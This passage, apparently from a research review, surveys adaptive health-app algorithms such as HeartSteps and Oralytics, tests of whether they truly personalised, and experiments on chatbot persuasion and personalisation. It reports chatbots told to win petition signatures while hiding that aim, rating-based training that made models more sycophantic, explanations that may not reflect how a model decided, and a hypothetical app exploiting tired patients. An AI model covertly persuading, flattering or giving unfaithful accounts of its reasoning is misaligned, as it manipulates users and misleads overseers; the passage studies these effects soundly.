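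The design also reveals habituation. Bad weather could make participants walk less in week six than in week one, but it would do so with or without a suggestion, so a shrinking difference between the two suggests that the messages are losing their effect. HeartSteps tested suggestions to walk and suggestions to take a break from sitting. With both kinds combined, a suggestion added 167 steps to the next half-hour at the start of the trial, an increase of 66%. The average over the six weeks was 35 steps, or 14%, and this smaller increase could have been chance. Suggestions to walk added 271 steps at first and 59 on average, while suggestions to take a break from sitting had no detectable effect. *Testing the Effects of App-Based Motivational Messages on Physical Activity*, a plan for a later trial, notes that the effect of messages also faded in a six-week DIAMANTE study with students.

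HeartSteps used fixed probabilities and did not learn during the trial, so these results show the message effects that a learning system would have to work with. A system that starts learning in week one gathers data while messages work best. By the time it has enough data to identify a good message, that message may have lost most of its effect. Repetition may make this worse. In REINFORCE, patients each received about 177 texts but on average only 28 different ones, so they saw each text about six times.

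A shrinking difference could also mean that the app has succeeded. If the suggestions lead someone to take up a daily walk, they will also walk when no suggestion is sent, and the difference will disappear. A 30-minute count can't distinguish this person from one who ignores every notification. It can also overstate success, for instance if a suggestion leads someone to take a walk at three o'clock that they had planned for five. Wolf, Mitra and Ertefaie (2026) observe that much of the research on micro-randomised trials has concentrated on such immediate responses. In *Nonparametric Estimation of Optimal Stochastic Just-In-Time Adaptive Interventions for Distal Outcomes*, they propose a way to use data from these trials to find the policy with the best result at the end of a study.

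### Oralytics: charging an algorithm for sending too much

To make a bandit take account of habituation, the designers of Oralytics, an app for people at risk of dental disease, changed its reward. As Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care*, explain, a toothbrush with sensors records each session, and the algorithm decides before every morning and evening session whether to send a prompt. Its reward is

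R = Q − C

where Q is the quality of the brushing and C is a charge for over-messaging. Q is the number of seconds spent brushing, minus the seconds spent pressing too hard, up to a maximum of 180. The algorithm pays the charge only if it sends a prompt, and the amount depends on the patient's past week, with recent days counting more. With the weights that Trella and colleagues planned to use, the charges were as follows.

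| Share of recent occasions with a prompt | Recent brushing quality of 111 or less | Recent brushing quality above 111 |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Over 50% and up to 80% | 0 | 100 |
| Over 80% | 100 | 200 |

If a patient brushes well and has recently received prompts on 60% of occasions, another prompt is worth sending only if the algorithm predicts that it will add more than 100 seconds of good brushing. Dentists recommend 120 seconds in total, so this requirement nearly rules out another prompt. The algorithm can send the same prompt to a patient who brushes badly without this requirement, because the designers assumed that people who already brush well lose patience with prompts sooner.

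Trella and colleagues tested the charge on simulated patients, who responded less after too many prompts and recovered after a quieter week. Algorithms with no charge did worst in every version of the simulation. But the simulated patients tired of prompts at exactly the thresholds that triggered the charge. The test therefore shows that the charge helps if the designers have guessed the thresholds correctly, but not whether real patients tire at 50%, 80% or some other point.

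The trial ran from September 2023 to July 2024 with 79 patients from dental clinics in Los Angeles, for 70 days each. In *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (2024), Trella, Zhang and colleagues found evidence that prompts helped in some situations, such as evenings after a week of poor brushing and few prompts, and did not help in others. The algorithm used a single policy for everyone, so two patients in the same situation had the same chance of a prompt. When the researchers reran the trial in a simulation built from its data, this shared policy produced an average brushing quality of 69.7 seconds. Separate algorithms for each patient, which had only 140 decisions each to learn from, produced 69.4.

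*Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation* (2024) describes Oralytics as a one-arm trial, in which every patient had the app. Such a trial can show where prompts help, but not whether patients brush better with the app than without it. Trella and colleagues planned a second phase with a randomised comparison.

### Who left, and how researchers counted them

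Messages can look effective in a trial if the analysis excludes patients who quit because the messages annoyed them. Suppose 100 patients use the shoulder app with messages and 100 use it without. In each group, 60 keen patients would do five sessions a week and 40 reluctant ones would do two, an average of 3.8. The messages persuade nobody to exercise more, but they irritate 20 of the reluctant patients so much that they delete the app and stop exercising. If the researchers analyse only the patients who remain, the message group averages 4.25 sessions, an apparent improvement of 12%. If they count everyone, the group averages 3.4, so the messages reduced exercise by 11%.

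REINFORCE comes closest to counting everyone. Lauffenburger and colleagues included all 60 patients in the main analysis, even the four who did not complete the trial (one in the group that received texts and three in the group that did not). DIAMANTE excluded 27 of its 195 recruits. Thirteen had never installed the app or had deleted it immediately, nine had less than 28 days of step data, and five had implausible step counts. Aguilera and colleagues justify the 28-day rule because the algorithm needed data before it could personalise. That makes sense for studying the algorithm, but a system meant to personalise quickly has to work for the people who leave in the first month. The rule probably did not favour the adaptive messages much, since it excluded few people and the three groups ended up almost equal in size.

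PEARL left out many more people, 43% of those enrolled. Some were too active to qualify. Others failed the researchers' test of whether they were still wearing the tracker, which required at least seven days with 500 steps or more in every month. The analysis therefore left out even the first month's results for a participant who stopped wearing the tracker in the second. It kept 55% of the control group, 57% of the random group and 59% of each of the other two. The random group's share was closer to that of the other two, so the comparison with random nudges is more trustworthy than the comparison with no nudges.

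These trials gave no sign that learned messages drove people away. In PEARL, the control group had the highest withdrawal rate, 13.5% against 11.3% overall, perhaps because its members realised that they were getting nothing. In DIAMANTE, step data were missing for an average of 14 days in the adaptive group, 20 in the random group and 26 in the control group. An ordinary app would probably lose more people, because DIAMANTE's participants had unusual support. When a phone stopped sending data, the system texted its owner every day, and after three more days a researcher called. Participants also received $40 for the first questionnaire and $70 for the last.

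These figures also measure patients' contact with the study rather than their pursuit of the goal. A missing day in DIAMANTE often meant only that the app was closed. A REINFORCE patient who moved the pills to another container would have looked like one who had stopped taking them. In Oralytics, the toothbrush recorded no brushing on 47.7% of occasions, and a patient who went to bed without brushing produced the same record as one who used a different toothbrush. Disengagement from the Oralytics app also affected the treatment. The app fetched its latest schedule of prompts only when the patient opened it, so patients who stopped opening it stayed on an old schedule that did not reflect their recent behaviour.

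Researchers who reuse the data exclude even more participants. *Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization* starts with 37 HeartSteps participants and drops the ten who never interacted with the app. *Advancing Behavioral Intervention and Theory Development for Mobile Health* sets out the plan for a year-long successor, HeartSteps II. *A dynamic Bayesian network approach to modeling engagement and walking behavior* uses ten of that trial's participants, chosen partly because less than 40% of their data was missing. These methods need rich data, and both analyses disclose how they selected participants. But an app designer who relies on the results will be designing for people who keep using the app.

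*Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (Liu, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes the algorithm for a newer trial, ADAPT, which is due to start in autumn 2026 and in which 75 people will use the system for 36 weeks. The algorithm keeps separate estimates of how much participants enjoy being active and how useful they find the app. When someone skips the weekly survey, it lowers its estimate of the app's usefulness to them, on the assumption that they are tired of the app. This is better than ignoring the missing survey, although a participant may also skip it because they are out walking. The reward is the participant's enjoyment of exercise, so the system directly aims for the kind of change in preferences that Carroll and colleagues found hard to evaluate.

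### What researchers can learn from these designs

Comparing the algorithm's messages with no messages, as in REINFORCE, can show that the whole package works. Adding a group that receives random messages, as in DIAMANTE and PEARL, can show that the algorithm's choices are better than chance. Neither comparison shows that the algorithm suited its choices to individuals. In DIAMANTE, the algorithm sent more messages about the benefits of walking (37% against 25% in the random group) and fewer meant to build confidence (19% against 26%). Aguilera and colleagues take this as a sign that participants received more relevant messages, but it could equally mean that some messages are better for almost everyone. In that case, a designer could fix the better mix once and send it to everyone without collecting any more data.

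Separating the two explanations would require another group that receives the mix of messages the algorithm ended up with, but in random order. None of the three trials, DIAMANTE, REINFORCE and PEARL, had such a group. Their main results also cover only the period when participants were still receiving messages, so they do not show whether anyone kept walking or taking their pills afterwards. In the version of the PEARL paper that the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* accepted in August, Lee, Hegde and colleagues (2026) describe long-term retention as a remaining challenge.

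Such a trial would have to be very large. With nearly 2,000 people in each group, PEARL had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 230 steps in the second month. Detecting the 147 steps by which learned nudges beat random ones would take almost 5,000 people per group. If a better general mix of nudges contributed to that gain, the part due to fitting nudges to individuals is smaller still, and halving an effect quadruples the number of people needed. Comparing groups is therefore not a realistic way for a clinic with 60 or 170 patients to find out whether a system personalised its nudges. The researchers have to look for evidence in the record of what the algorithm chose for each patient and what happened next.

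## Checking what a system learned and why it intervened

The record of an app's choices can look personalised when it only reflects luck. Suppose two patients each have a 35% chance of exercising after either of two messages, and the shoulder app has sent each patient both messages ten times. One patient has exercised five times after message A and twice after message B, and the other twice after A and five times after B. Chance alone produces a gap at least that wide in about one patient in four. Using Thompson sampling, the app would send A to the first patient about 91% of the time, and B to the second equally often. Because each patient would rarely get the other message, the app would be slow to correct its mistake. A physiotherapist comparing the two histories would think the app had learned which message suits each patient.

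### Rerunning the algorithm on people who do not differ

Ghosh, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Did we personalize?*, developed a test for this kind of illusion. They used data from a later HeartSteps trial of 91 people with high blood pressure. Five times a day, the app used a separate bandit algorithm for each person to decide whether to send an activity suggestion. The algorithm's reward was based on the person's steps over the next half-hour. Before each decision, it predicted how much a suggestion would help. For one user, the prediction stayed above zero in every situation after the first few days, which made it look as if suggestions always helped this person.

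The test has four steps:

1. Turn the pattern into a number. Here it is the share of days on which the forecast was positive, and a share of at least 90% or at most 10% counts as a consistent pattern.
2. Fit a model of each user's steps, then set the effect of suggestions in that model to zero. Keep the user's real circumstances and the unexplained ups and downs in their steps.
3. Run the same algorithm on these altered users 500 times, with new random draws each time.
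4. Compare the number of users who showed the pattern in the real trial with the numbers in the 500 simulated trials.

Of the 63 users with enough data, 18 showed a consistent pattern. That count is weak evidence of learning, because about 20% of the simulated trials, in which suggestions had no effect, produced a more extreme one. But it combines two opposite patterns. Seventeen users had consistently positive forecasts, more than in any simulated trial, and only one had consistently negative forecasts, fewer than in every simulated trial. Simulated people who gained nothing from suggestions often ended up with negative forecasts, probably because the algorithm deducted an allowance for the delayed negative effects of sending too many. When Ghosh and colleagues compared each of the 18 users with simulations of that user, 13 had scores that chance would rarely produce, while the other five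 could easily have been luck.

The same method can test whether the algorithm learned to respond to a particular fact about the situation. The researchers remove only that fact's influence from the simulated users.

| Fact about the situation | Users whose forecasts consistently depended on it | Simulated trials without that influence |
|---|---|---|
| Whether steps at that time of day had varied unusually over the past week | 39 of 60 | Never as many |
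| Whether the user was away from home and work | 7 of 12 | Never as many |
| Whether the user had used the app much the day before | 4 of 43 | Typically more |

The trial's designers had expected app use to matter, so the last result gave them a reason to rethink how they measured it.

A pattern that passes this test is unlikely to be an accident of the algorithm's random choices, but it may not be specific to one user. Always sending suggestions might serve the 17 users with positive forecasts just as well. Most of the 39 users in the first row also had higher forecasts at times of day when their walking had been regular, so one shared rule might capture much of what the separate bandits learned. The test also assumes that the model of users' steps is correct, and that earlier suggestions did not affect circumstances such as app use.

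Trella and colleagues applied the test to 16 situations in Oralytics, the toothbrushing trial. One was a morning after a week of poor brushing, when the patient had received prompts on 45% of recent occasions and had not opened the app the day before. The forecast benefit of a prompt in this situation rose during the trial. The forecasts looked much the same when the researchers reran the trial with simulated patients who did not benefit from prompts in that situation, so the rise may not have reflected learning.

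### When the algorithm's model is wrong

Designers often give an algorithm a model of behaviour that they know is too simple. Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, explain that a richer model's estimates can vary too much when data are scarce. The algorithm may select better messages with the simple model, but that model can make it harder for scientists to find out later which messages worked.

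Guo and Xu (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Misspecified Contextual Bandits*, show how with a small simulation. There are two equally common situations, coded −4 and 1, and two options. Option A is worth 1/2 on average in both situations and option B only 1/12, so A is always better. The algorithm wrongly assumes that an option's value is some number θ multiplied by the situation's code. If an option is really worth c, and a share q of its uses fall in situation −4, the best-fitting θ is

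θ = c(1 − 5q) / (1 + 15q)

The estimate therefore depends on when the algorithm has used the option. Suppose early luck leads it to use A almost only in situation −4 and B almost only in situation 1, with q at 0.99 for A and 0.01 for B. It then values A at about 0.50 in situation −4 but at −0.12 in situation 1, where it values B at 0.07. So it keeps using A in situation −4 and B in situation 1, and the new data confirm its estimates. If early luck goes the other way, it keeps using B in situation −4 and A in situation 1. Either way, it uses the worse option about half the time.

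Guo and Xu ran the simulation 2,500 times, for 10,000 steps each, and the algorithm's choices settled near one of two policies. An ordinary regression on the data would also give one of two answers, depending on the run. One remedy is to weight each outcome by 1 divided by the probability that the algorithm would choose that option. A message that had a 20% chance of being sent then counts five times, and one that had an 80% chance counts 1.25 times. On average, this corrects for the algorithm choosing some options more often than others, but the usual confidence intervals can still be wrong if the algorithm could have settled near a different policy. Guo and Xu therefore recommend algorithms that give every option a minimum probability and adjust the probabilities smoothly as the forecasts change, instead of switching abruptly to the option that looks best. Oralytics used a smooth rule of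 this kind.

When an app pools data from all its patients, each patient's messages depend on how the others responded, so the patients no longer provide independent evidence. According to Gazi and colleagues, this generally invalidates standard methods that assume independence. Statisticians have worked out corrected, wider margins of error for some simple pooling algorithms with smooth policies, but not yet for methods that mix group and individual data, such as IntelligentPooling.

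### Who needs an explanation

A statistical test of whether a system learned is useful to a scientist but would mean little to a patient reading a message. At least four kinds of people might ask why an app intervened, and they need different answers.

| Who asks | Question | What would help to answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | Why this message now? | The facts that the app used, in plain words, and whose goal the message serves |
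| Physiotherapist | Is it safe to continue? | Signs of pain or missed exercises, and what the app will do next |
| Scientist | Which intervention works for whom? | The probability of each option at every decision, the outcomes and a test against chance |
| Regulator | Did the app target a weakness? | The reward, the full list of inputs and reruns of past decisions with one input changed |

An honest explanation of why an app sent a reminder may not satisfy the patient. For example, the patient might not have exercised by six, which gave the app a 60% chance of sending a reminder, and a random draw then triggered it. An app that mentioned only the missed session would leave out part of the cause.

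The regulator's question is harder. To examine the version of the shoulder app that secretly picks moments when the patient is least likely to resist, an investigator could rerun a month of its decisions with every bad night's sleep changed to a good one. If the probability of a message changed, the app was using sleep data to time its messages. If nothing changed, the app might still be detecting tiredness from other data, such as late-night phone use. Reruns can't show whether the operator meant to exploit tired patients, though the choice of reward and the design documents might.

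### Records, limits and monitoring

Investigators can rerun decisions only if the app has kept the right records. *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* (Ghosh, Gullapalli and colleagues, 2025) recommends storing every input, decision, update and state of the model, along with the "seeds" used to generate random draws. With the seed, an investigator can repeat the exact draw that led to a message. The teams behind Oralytics and MiWaves, an app to help young adults use less cannabis, recalculated their models after each update and checked them against the logs. This was easier for MiWaves because it used a simple model with an exact formula for updates. An exact formula also makes the chainworld coach's policy easy to inspect.

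When step counts arrived late in HeartSteps, the algorithm used estimates, which the system later overwrote with the true counts. This made the walking data more accurate but erased the algorithm's original inputs, so researchers can no longer fully reconstruct some of its decisions. The test in *Did we personalize?* had to use the corrected data.

A learning app also needs closer monitoring than an ordinary treatment because, as *Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation* explains, a fault in one decision can also affect later treatments. During the MiWaves pilot, developers found that the algorithm was getting the time of day wrong. They corrected the error while the study was running and gave the new version its own number, so analysts could tell which version had made each decision.

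*Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (2024) warns that keeping an algorithm working as intended can become difficult and expensive unless researchers plan for it. The Oralytics team wrote rules in advance for handling failures. Every morning the system prepared a schedule of prompts for the rest of each patient's 70 days. When the service went down for two days in November 2023, affecting 23 patients, their phones could keep following the last schedule they had received. If the system could not build a schedule, it gave each prompt a 50% chance of being sent. Without these rules, staff would have had to improvise, and it would have been harder to establish afterwards what treatment the patients had received.

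Designers can also limit how much a policy can change. The HeartSteps algorithm had to keep the probability of a suggestion between 20% and 80%, however certain its estimates became. This protected users if those estimates were wrong, and preserved the comparisons that researchers needed. But users whom suggestions did not help still received one on about a fifth of the occasions when they were available.

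### Language models that read and write messages

A bandit can use only the facts that its designers have turned into numbers. If a patient has twisted an ankle and the app has no field for injuries, the bandit will keep suggesting walks. To address this, Karine and Marlin (2025), in *Enhancing Adaptive Behavioral Interventions with LLM Inference from Participant-Described States*, tested a system in which people describe how they are in their own words. The bandit proposes a message, and a language model uses the person's description to decide whether to block it. The language model doesn't write any messages, so the designers keep control of the content.

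The test used simulated people and ran for up to 50 days, with one decision a day. Sometimes the people became unable to walk, which the bandit could not detect, and messages sent at those times made them more likely to drop out. ChatGPT had written the simulated people's descriptions in advance. The largest of three language models, Llama 3 70B, judged 99.9% of the descriptions correctly, and the two smaller models judged 88% and 92% correctly. When people often became unable to walk, the bandit did much better with the filter than without it. In one scenario where badly timed messages strongly increased the risk of dropping out, every simulated person dropped out early under the ordinary bandit. The filter made little difference when people rarely became unable to walk.

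Part of this gain may come from sending fewer messages rather than from understanding the descriptions. The most accurate language model did not produce the best results overall. Karine and Marlin suggest that blocking messages also reduced habituation by giving people a rest from them, and the smaller models blocked more messages by mistake. Comparing the system with a filter that blocked the same number of messages at random would separate the two effects. Real descriptions would also be harder to judge. For example, a shoulder patient who writes "a bit sore, same as yesterday" may need rest or may be recovering normally.

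The simulated reasons for not walking included injuries and "I do not want to walk". An app that sends no message after reading the second reason respects the patient's wishes, at least for that day, but a different app could use the same reason to decide when to pressure the patient.

A language model could also choose the interventions itself or write new ones. In January 2026, Gazi and colleagues reported that no study had yet let a language model reason about and choose from a fixed set of interventions with real people in a live system. The closest examples were open-ended chatbots, such as tutors and health coaches. These can adapt to details that no designer anticipated, but they are harder to check because the resampling test and the weighting method both require a list of what the app could have sent and the probability of each option. A chatbot that composes every sentence has no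 such list. A designer could keep one by letting a bandit choose the type of message, such as encouragement or a plain reminder, and having the language model write only the wording. Reviewers could then use the log to check why the system chose that type of message, but they still couldn't check why it chose those words.

A language model's explanation of its decision is more generated text, which is not guaranteed to describe the process that produced the decision. Karine and Marlin had their language models answer guiding questions before giving a verdict. Performance fell on average when they removed parts of the prompt, including these questions, so the written reasoning may have helped. But they measured only whether the verdicts were right, not whether the stated reasons had caused them.

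An investigator can test a stated reason by changing the facts given to the system. Suppose the shoulder app recommends rest and lists the patient's mention of a sore joint as the reason. If it still recommends rest after the investigator deletes the soreness from the description, the decision did not depend on that reason. If the recommendation changes when the investigator alters only the patient's subscription renewal date, the explanation is incomplete. Even if a reason passes both checks, the app may give it only because such reasons keep patients subscribed, much as Klenk's politician gives rational arguments to win votes.

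## Experiments on how much personal information adds to a chatbot's influence

A chatbot may change what a patient does because it argues well, because it knows something about that patient, or both. To separate these effects, researchers have to test the same chatbot on two groups and give it personal information about only one of them. Many experiments on AI persuasion instead compare a chatbot with no chatbot or with a human, which shows how much influence a conversation has.

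### Getting people to act

In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether a short chat could get people to sign a real petition. In two experiments with 14,779 UK adults, they assigned each participant a petition on a subject such as nuclear weapons, voting reform or the treatment of pigs. Most participants then talked for about seven minutes to a leading AI model instructed to get them to sign without revealing that aim. A control group chatted about a neutral topic such as recycling. The researchers counted a signature only if the participant went to the petition page, entered a name and email address, and submitted them.

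The chats raised the rate of petition signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. They also raised donations to the organisations behind the petitions, though only by 8 pence on average.

Different approaches were best for changing opinions and for winning signatures. In the second experiment, the researchers compared eight strategies. Supplying facts about the issue was one of the best ways to increase support for a petition but the worst way to get people to sign it, adding 16.2 points. Letting the model combine all the strategies increased signing the most, by 23.7 points. In the first experiment, factual prompts had nearly three times as much effect on support as other prompts, but about the same effect on signing.

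Across the eight strategies, effects on attitudes and effects on signing were barely correlated (r = 0.18, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none). In the first experiment, the correlation across 15 combinations of model and prompt was 0.05. The researchers preregistered this test (committed to it before collecting data) only for the second experiment. Eight strategies are also too few to measure a correlation precisely, and a result of 0.18 is compatible with anything from about −0.6 to 0.8. The poor performance of factual arguments is better evidence that effects on opinion and action can differ, because it appeared in both experiments.

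An exploratory analysis suggests this is because attitudes changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition beforehand, while signing rose mainly among those who had. The shoulder patient resembles the existing supporters, since they already want to recover and need to get started, but their exercises take three months, whereas signing a petition takes a minute.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with skilled people in four preregistered experiments. They recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the policy issues, spent about eight paid hours researching them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI models still moved opinions 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than the debaters did. Among people who had opposed the policy they discussed, 48% supported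 it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the different groups of human persuaders. In the last experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations to Save the Children.

The AI's advantage seems to have come from the amount of information it could supply. The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write, while the AI's averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once. The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters a tool for practising against the AI and seeing what it would have said in their place. The coached debaters still trailed by 4.1 points, but when the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with them. Length and speed were limited together, so the experiment can't show which matters more, but a chatbot needs no personal information to write long replies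 or to write them quickly.

### Experiments that isolate personal information

Matz, Teeny and colleagues found in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024) that tailoring written adverts and appeals can make them more persuasive. In seven small studies with 1,788 people in total, they had language models write messages for particular psychological profiles, then tested whether people with those profiles responded better to them. The matching message had a statistically significant advantage in 20 of 33 such tests. Telling people that an AI had written the adverts for particular personalities made no detectable difference.

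Most of these tests compared messages written for different profiles. For example, extraverts saw one iPhone advert written for outgoing people and another written for reserved people. If they preferred the first, it may have been unusually good for them, or the second unusually bad. A company deciding whether to personalise needs to know how a tailored advert compares with a generic one, which this comparison doesn't measure.

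Only the last study, with 297 people, made that comparison. The researchers knew the participants' personalities from questionnaires completed six to nine months earlier, and had ChatGPT write adverts for each person's most extreme trait. For someone low in conscientiousness, the advert for a weekend in Rome promised a lie-in and no schedule. People whose first Rome advert was personalised said they would pay $117 more for the trip than those whose first was not, on a scale that went up to $2,000. For a pair of sneakers the difference was $5, which could have been chance. Nobody actually bought anything. In a preregistered study of 320 people who saw one version of each message, matching improved the messages' ratings but had no significant effect on what people said they would pay or donate.

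In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 Americans debate live with either another person or GPT-4 for about ten minutes, on topics such as school uniforms. In some debates the opponent received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

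People who debated personalised GPT-4 had 81% higher odds of ending in greater agreement with their opponent than people who debated a human with no personal information. Personalised GPT-4 was the more persuasive of the two in 64% of the cases where they differed. The 81% figure combines the effect of the AI with the effect of the information. Plain GPT-4 had 22% higher odds than the human, though that difference could have been chance. Dividing 1.81 by 1.22 gives personalised GPT-4 about 49% higher odds than plain GPT-4. This difference only just reached statistical significance (P = 0.04), with 150 debates on each side, so the true advantage could be much smaller. The same six facts did not detectably help human debaters, perhaps because they had only a few minutes to use them.

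The largest test found the smallest gain. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, a study published in Science, had 76,977 UK adults discuss 707 political issues with 19 models. They personalised the conversations in three ways:

- They put the participant's starting opinion, and the participant's written reasons for it, into the chatbot's instructions.
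- They trained models on earlier conversations together with those answers and nine further facts, such as age, gender and party.
- They used all this information to train a second model, which picked the most persuasive of several possible replies.

On average, personalisation moved opinions by an extra 0.43 points on a 100-point scale, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.64. No method of personalisation added more than 1 point in any experiment. For comparison, the average conversation moved opinions by 9.4 points. Instructing the model to use facts and evidence added 2.29 points compared with simply instructing it to be persuasive, and a newer version of GPT-4o moved opinions 3.5 points more than an older one. Each extra factual claim in a conversation was associated with a further 0.30 points, so personalisation added about as much as one and a half extra claims.

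When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to use information, it made more claims, but the share that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. Among people who had talked to GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the original effect remained a month later.

### Why the results differ

The table compares tests in which some people got a personalised version and others a generic one, so it includes only the last of Matz and colleagues' studies.

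| Study | What the system knew | What people reported | Gain from personalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matz and colleagues | One personality trait | The price they would pay | $117 for a trip, nothing clear for sneakers |
| Salvi and colleagues | Six demographic facts | Agreement from 1 to 5 | About 49% higher odds |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Starting opinion and reasons, sometimes with nine more facts | Agreement from 0 to 100 | 0.43 points |

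The results differ partly because the studies measured different outcomes. The price people say they would pay for a holiday is probably easier to shift than their opinion about immigration or taxes. The product matters too. Matz and colleagues suggest that a trip to Rome has more aspects to emphasise than a pair of shoes.

The comparison conditions also differ in how much the message could adapt to the reader. A generic advert is the same for every reader, but a chatbot with no personal information can still respond to what the person writes, for example by answering an objection that a policy costs too much. The Science study therefore measured how much information supplied in advance adds to a conversation that is already partly tailored. In the debates with GPT-4, the researchers limited it to one or two sentences per stage, so it could not win by sheer quantity, and choosing the right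 argument may have mattered more. Salvi and colleagues found no difference in writing style between the personalised and plain versions, and suspect that the personalised version raised different points.

Some kinds of data are also more useful than others. Age and employment do little to predict which argument will persuade someone, but a personality trait may suggest how to describe a holiday to them. Hackenburg and Margetts found no benefit from tailoring written political messages to demographic facts. When critics warned against reading too much into this result, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) agreed in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* that it did not show personalisation to be ineffective. They had tested only one model and one way of prompting it, and they expected other experiments to find an advantage.

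Finally, in a study as small as 150 debates per group, only a large difference reaches statistical significance, so a significant result is likely to be an overestimate. For political opinions, the Science study deserves the most weight, and it makes a large average gain from the methods it tested very unlikely. But none of these systems had a record of how each user had responded to earlier attempts to influence them, which a health app would have after a few weeks.

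### Five days of advice

Chatbots that remember their users come closer to having such a record. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), at Google DeepMind, had 992 people discuss their relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot received summaries of the earlier conversations, a second group's received a profile based on a long survey about the person's life and personality, and the control group's had no prior information about them.

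The researchers corrected the preregistered results for the number of tests because, with many tests, a few will look significant by chance. They did not correct the exploratory results, so those are weaker evidence.

| Outcome, compared with the control group | Memory | Survey | Type of test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the chatbot | No clear difference | No clear difference | Preregistered |
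| Impossible suggestions accepted | No clear difference | No clear difference | Preregistered |
| Self-reported disclosure | No clear difference | No clear difference | Preregistered |
| Regret about sharing information or about decisions | No clear difference | No clear difference | Preregistered |
| Comfort asking human experts for advice | No clear difference | Higher | Preregistered, but with a changed analysis |
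| Plausible suggestions accepted | More | No clear difference | Exploratory |
| Uptake of advice after the first session | Lower | Lower | Exploratory |
| Personal disclosures counted in the transcripts | Rose faster | No clear difference | Exploratory |

The test with impossible suggestions came after the last session. Participants had to find new uses for a household object and believed that part of their bonus depended on giving plausible answers. The chatbot offered some ideas that could not work. Personalisation did not make people more likely to accept these, which is reassuring evidence against blind trust, at least in a task where people believed mistakes would cost them money.

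In the first session the memory group's chatbot had nothing to remember, so the lower uptake of advice is hard to explain as a reaction against a chatbot that knows too much. That chatbot differed from the control group's only in its instructions about how to personalise, and those instructions may have made its advice less appealing. Uptake later rose in every group, fastest in the survey group.

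People in the memory group did not describe their conversations as more intimate than other participants did, yet the number of personal details in their messages grew faster. This shows why it helps to look at behaviour as well as questionnaires. The difference was small: averaged over the five days, they made 3.34 disclosures per conversation, compared with 3.04 in the control group, and this narrowly missed significance after correction.

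Repeated use had clearer effects than personalisation. In all three groups, people felt closer to the chatbot with each session, described deeper conversations and rated it as more competent and useful. These results leave out the roughly one in ten people who started but did not finish. The study also had no group that answered the same daily questions without using a chatbot, so some of the change may have come from thinking about relationships every day.

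### A month of warmth

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) followed 2,028 UK adults who talked to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make it more or less "relationship-seeking". At one end it was cold and formal, and at the other it joked, expressed feelings and acted like a friend. Separately, they gave half the participants a chatbot that remembered previous conversations.

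At first, people rated the warm models 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap was 4 points. Attachment did not fade in the same way. People with warm models reported more sadness when each week's conversations ended, by 6 points on average, and after a month they were more inclined to seek AI companionship. The researchers estimate that for every 23 people given a warm model instead of a cold one, one additional person came to want it more while liking it less. The warm models did not detectably improve wellbeing. Moderately warm models had the strongest effects, because people found the most effusive ones off-putting.

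Memory had far less effect than warmth. Participants noticed it, rating the chatbot's apparent memory at 84 out of 100, compared with 33 in the group without it. But it had no detectable effect on how much they liked the chatbot or on their wellbeing. It moved them 3 points towards seeing the chatbot as a friend and 4.5 points towards thinking AI seems conscious, compared with about 14 and 11 points for warmth. Even among people whose chatbot had no memory, those with warm models thought it was more personalised. A company can therefore make users feel somewhat known without using any data about them.

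### What people prefer

A model can also adapt to a person through training instead of memory. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) went back to 530 people from 52 countries who had rated chatbot replies two years earlier. They trained one version of a small Llama model on ratings pooled from many people, and another on the same ratings plus a learned profile of each person. A third version had no extra training but had a written description of the person in its instructions, and a fourth was the generic model. Participants talked to all four without knowing which was which.

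On a 100-point scale, participants rated the version with individual profiles 5.8 points above the generic model, and the version trained on pooled ratings 4.3 points above it. Most of the gain therefore came from other people's data, and adapting to the individual added about 1.5 points. The version with a written description scored 3.6 points below the generic model, largely because it gave shorter replies.

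The experiment measured what people liked, not what influenced them. But training on their ratings also made the models more sycophantic and relationship-seeking, and people rated such replies more highly. Williams and colleagues found a stronger form of this effect when they trained models on simulated approval. The month-long trial gives reason to doubt that high ratings for warmth in a single session would last.

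Kirk and colleagues also had GPT-4o play each participant, using that person's profile. The simulated users ranked the four models correctly overall. But when the simulated users held their own conversations, they picked the real person's favourite model in only 32% of trials, compared with 25% for guessing. So a simulation can show which method works best on average but reveal little about what a particular person prefers, which personalisation depends on.

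Participants found methods based on stated preferences or ratings more acceptable (an average score of 74 out of 100) than methods that infer things from sources such as chat history or psychological traits (53).

### The missing test

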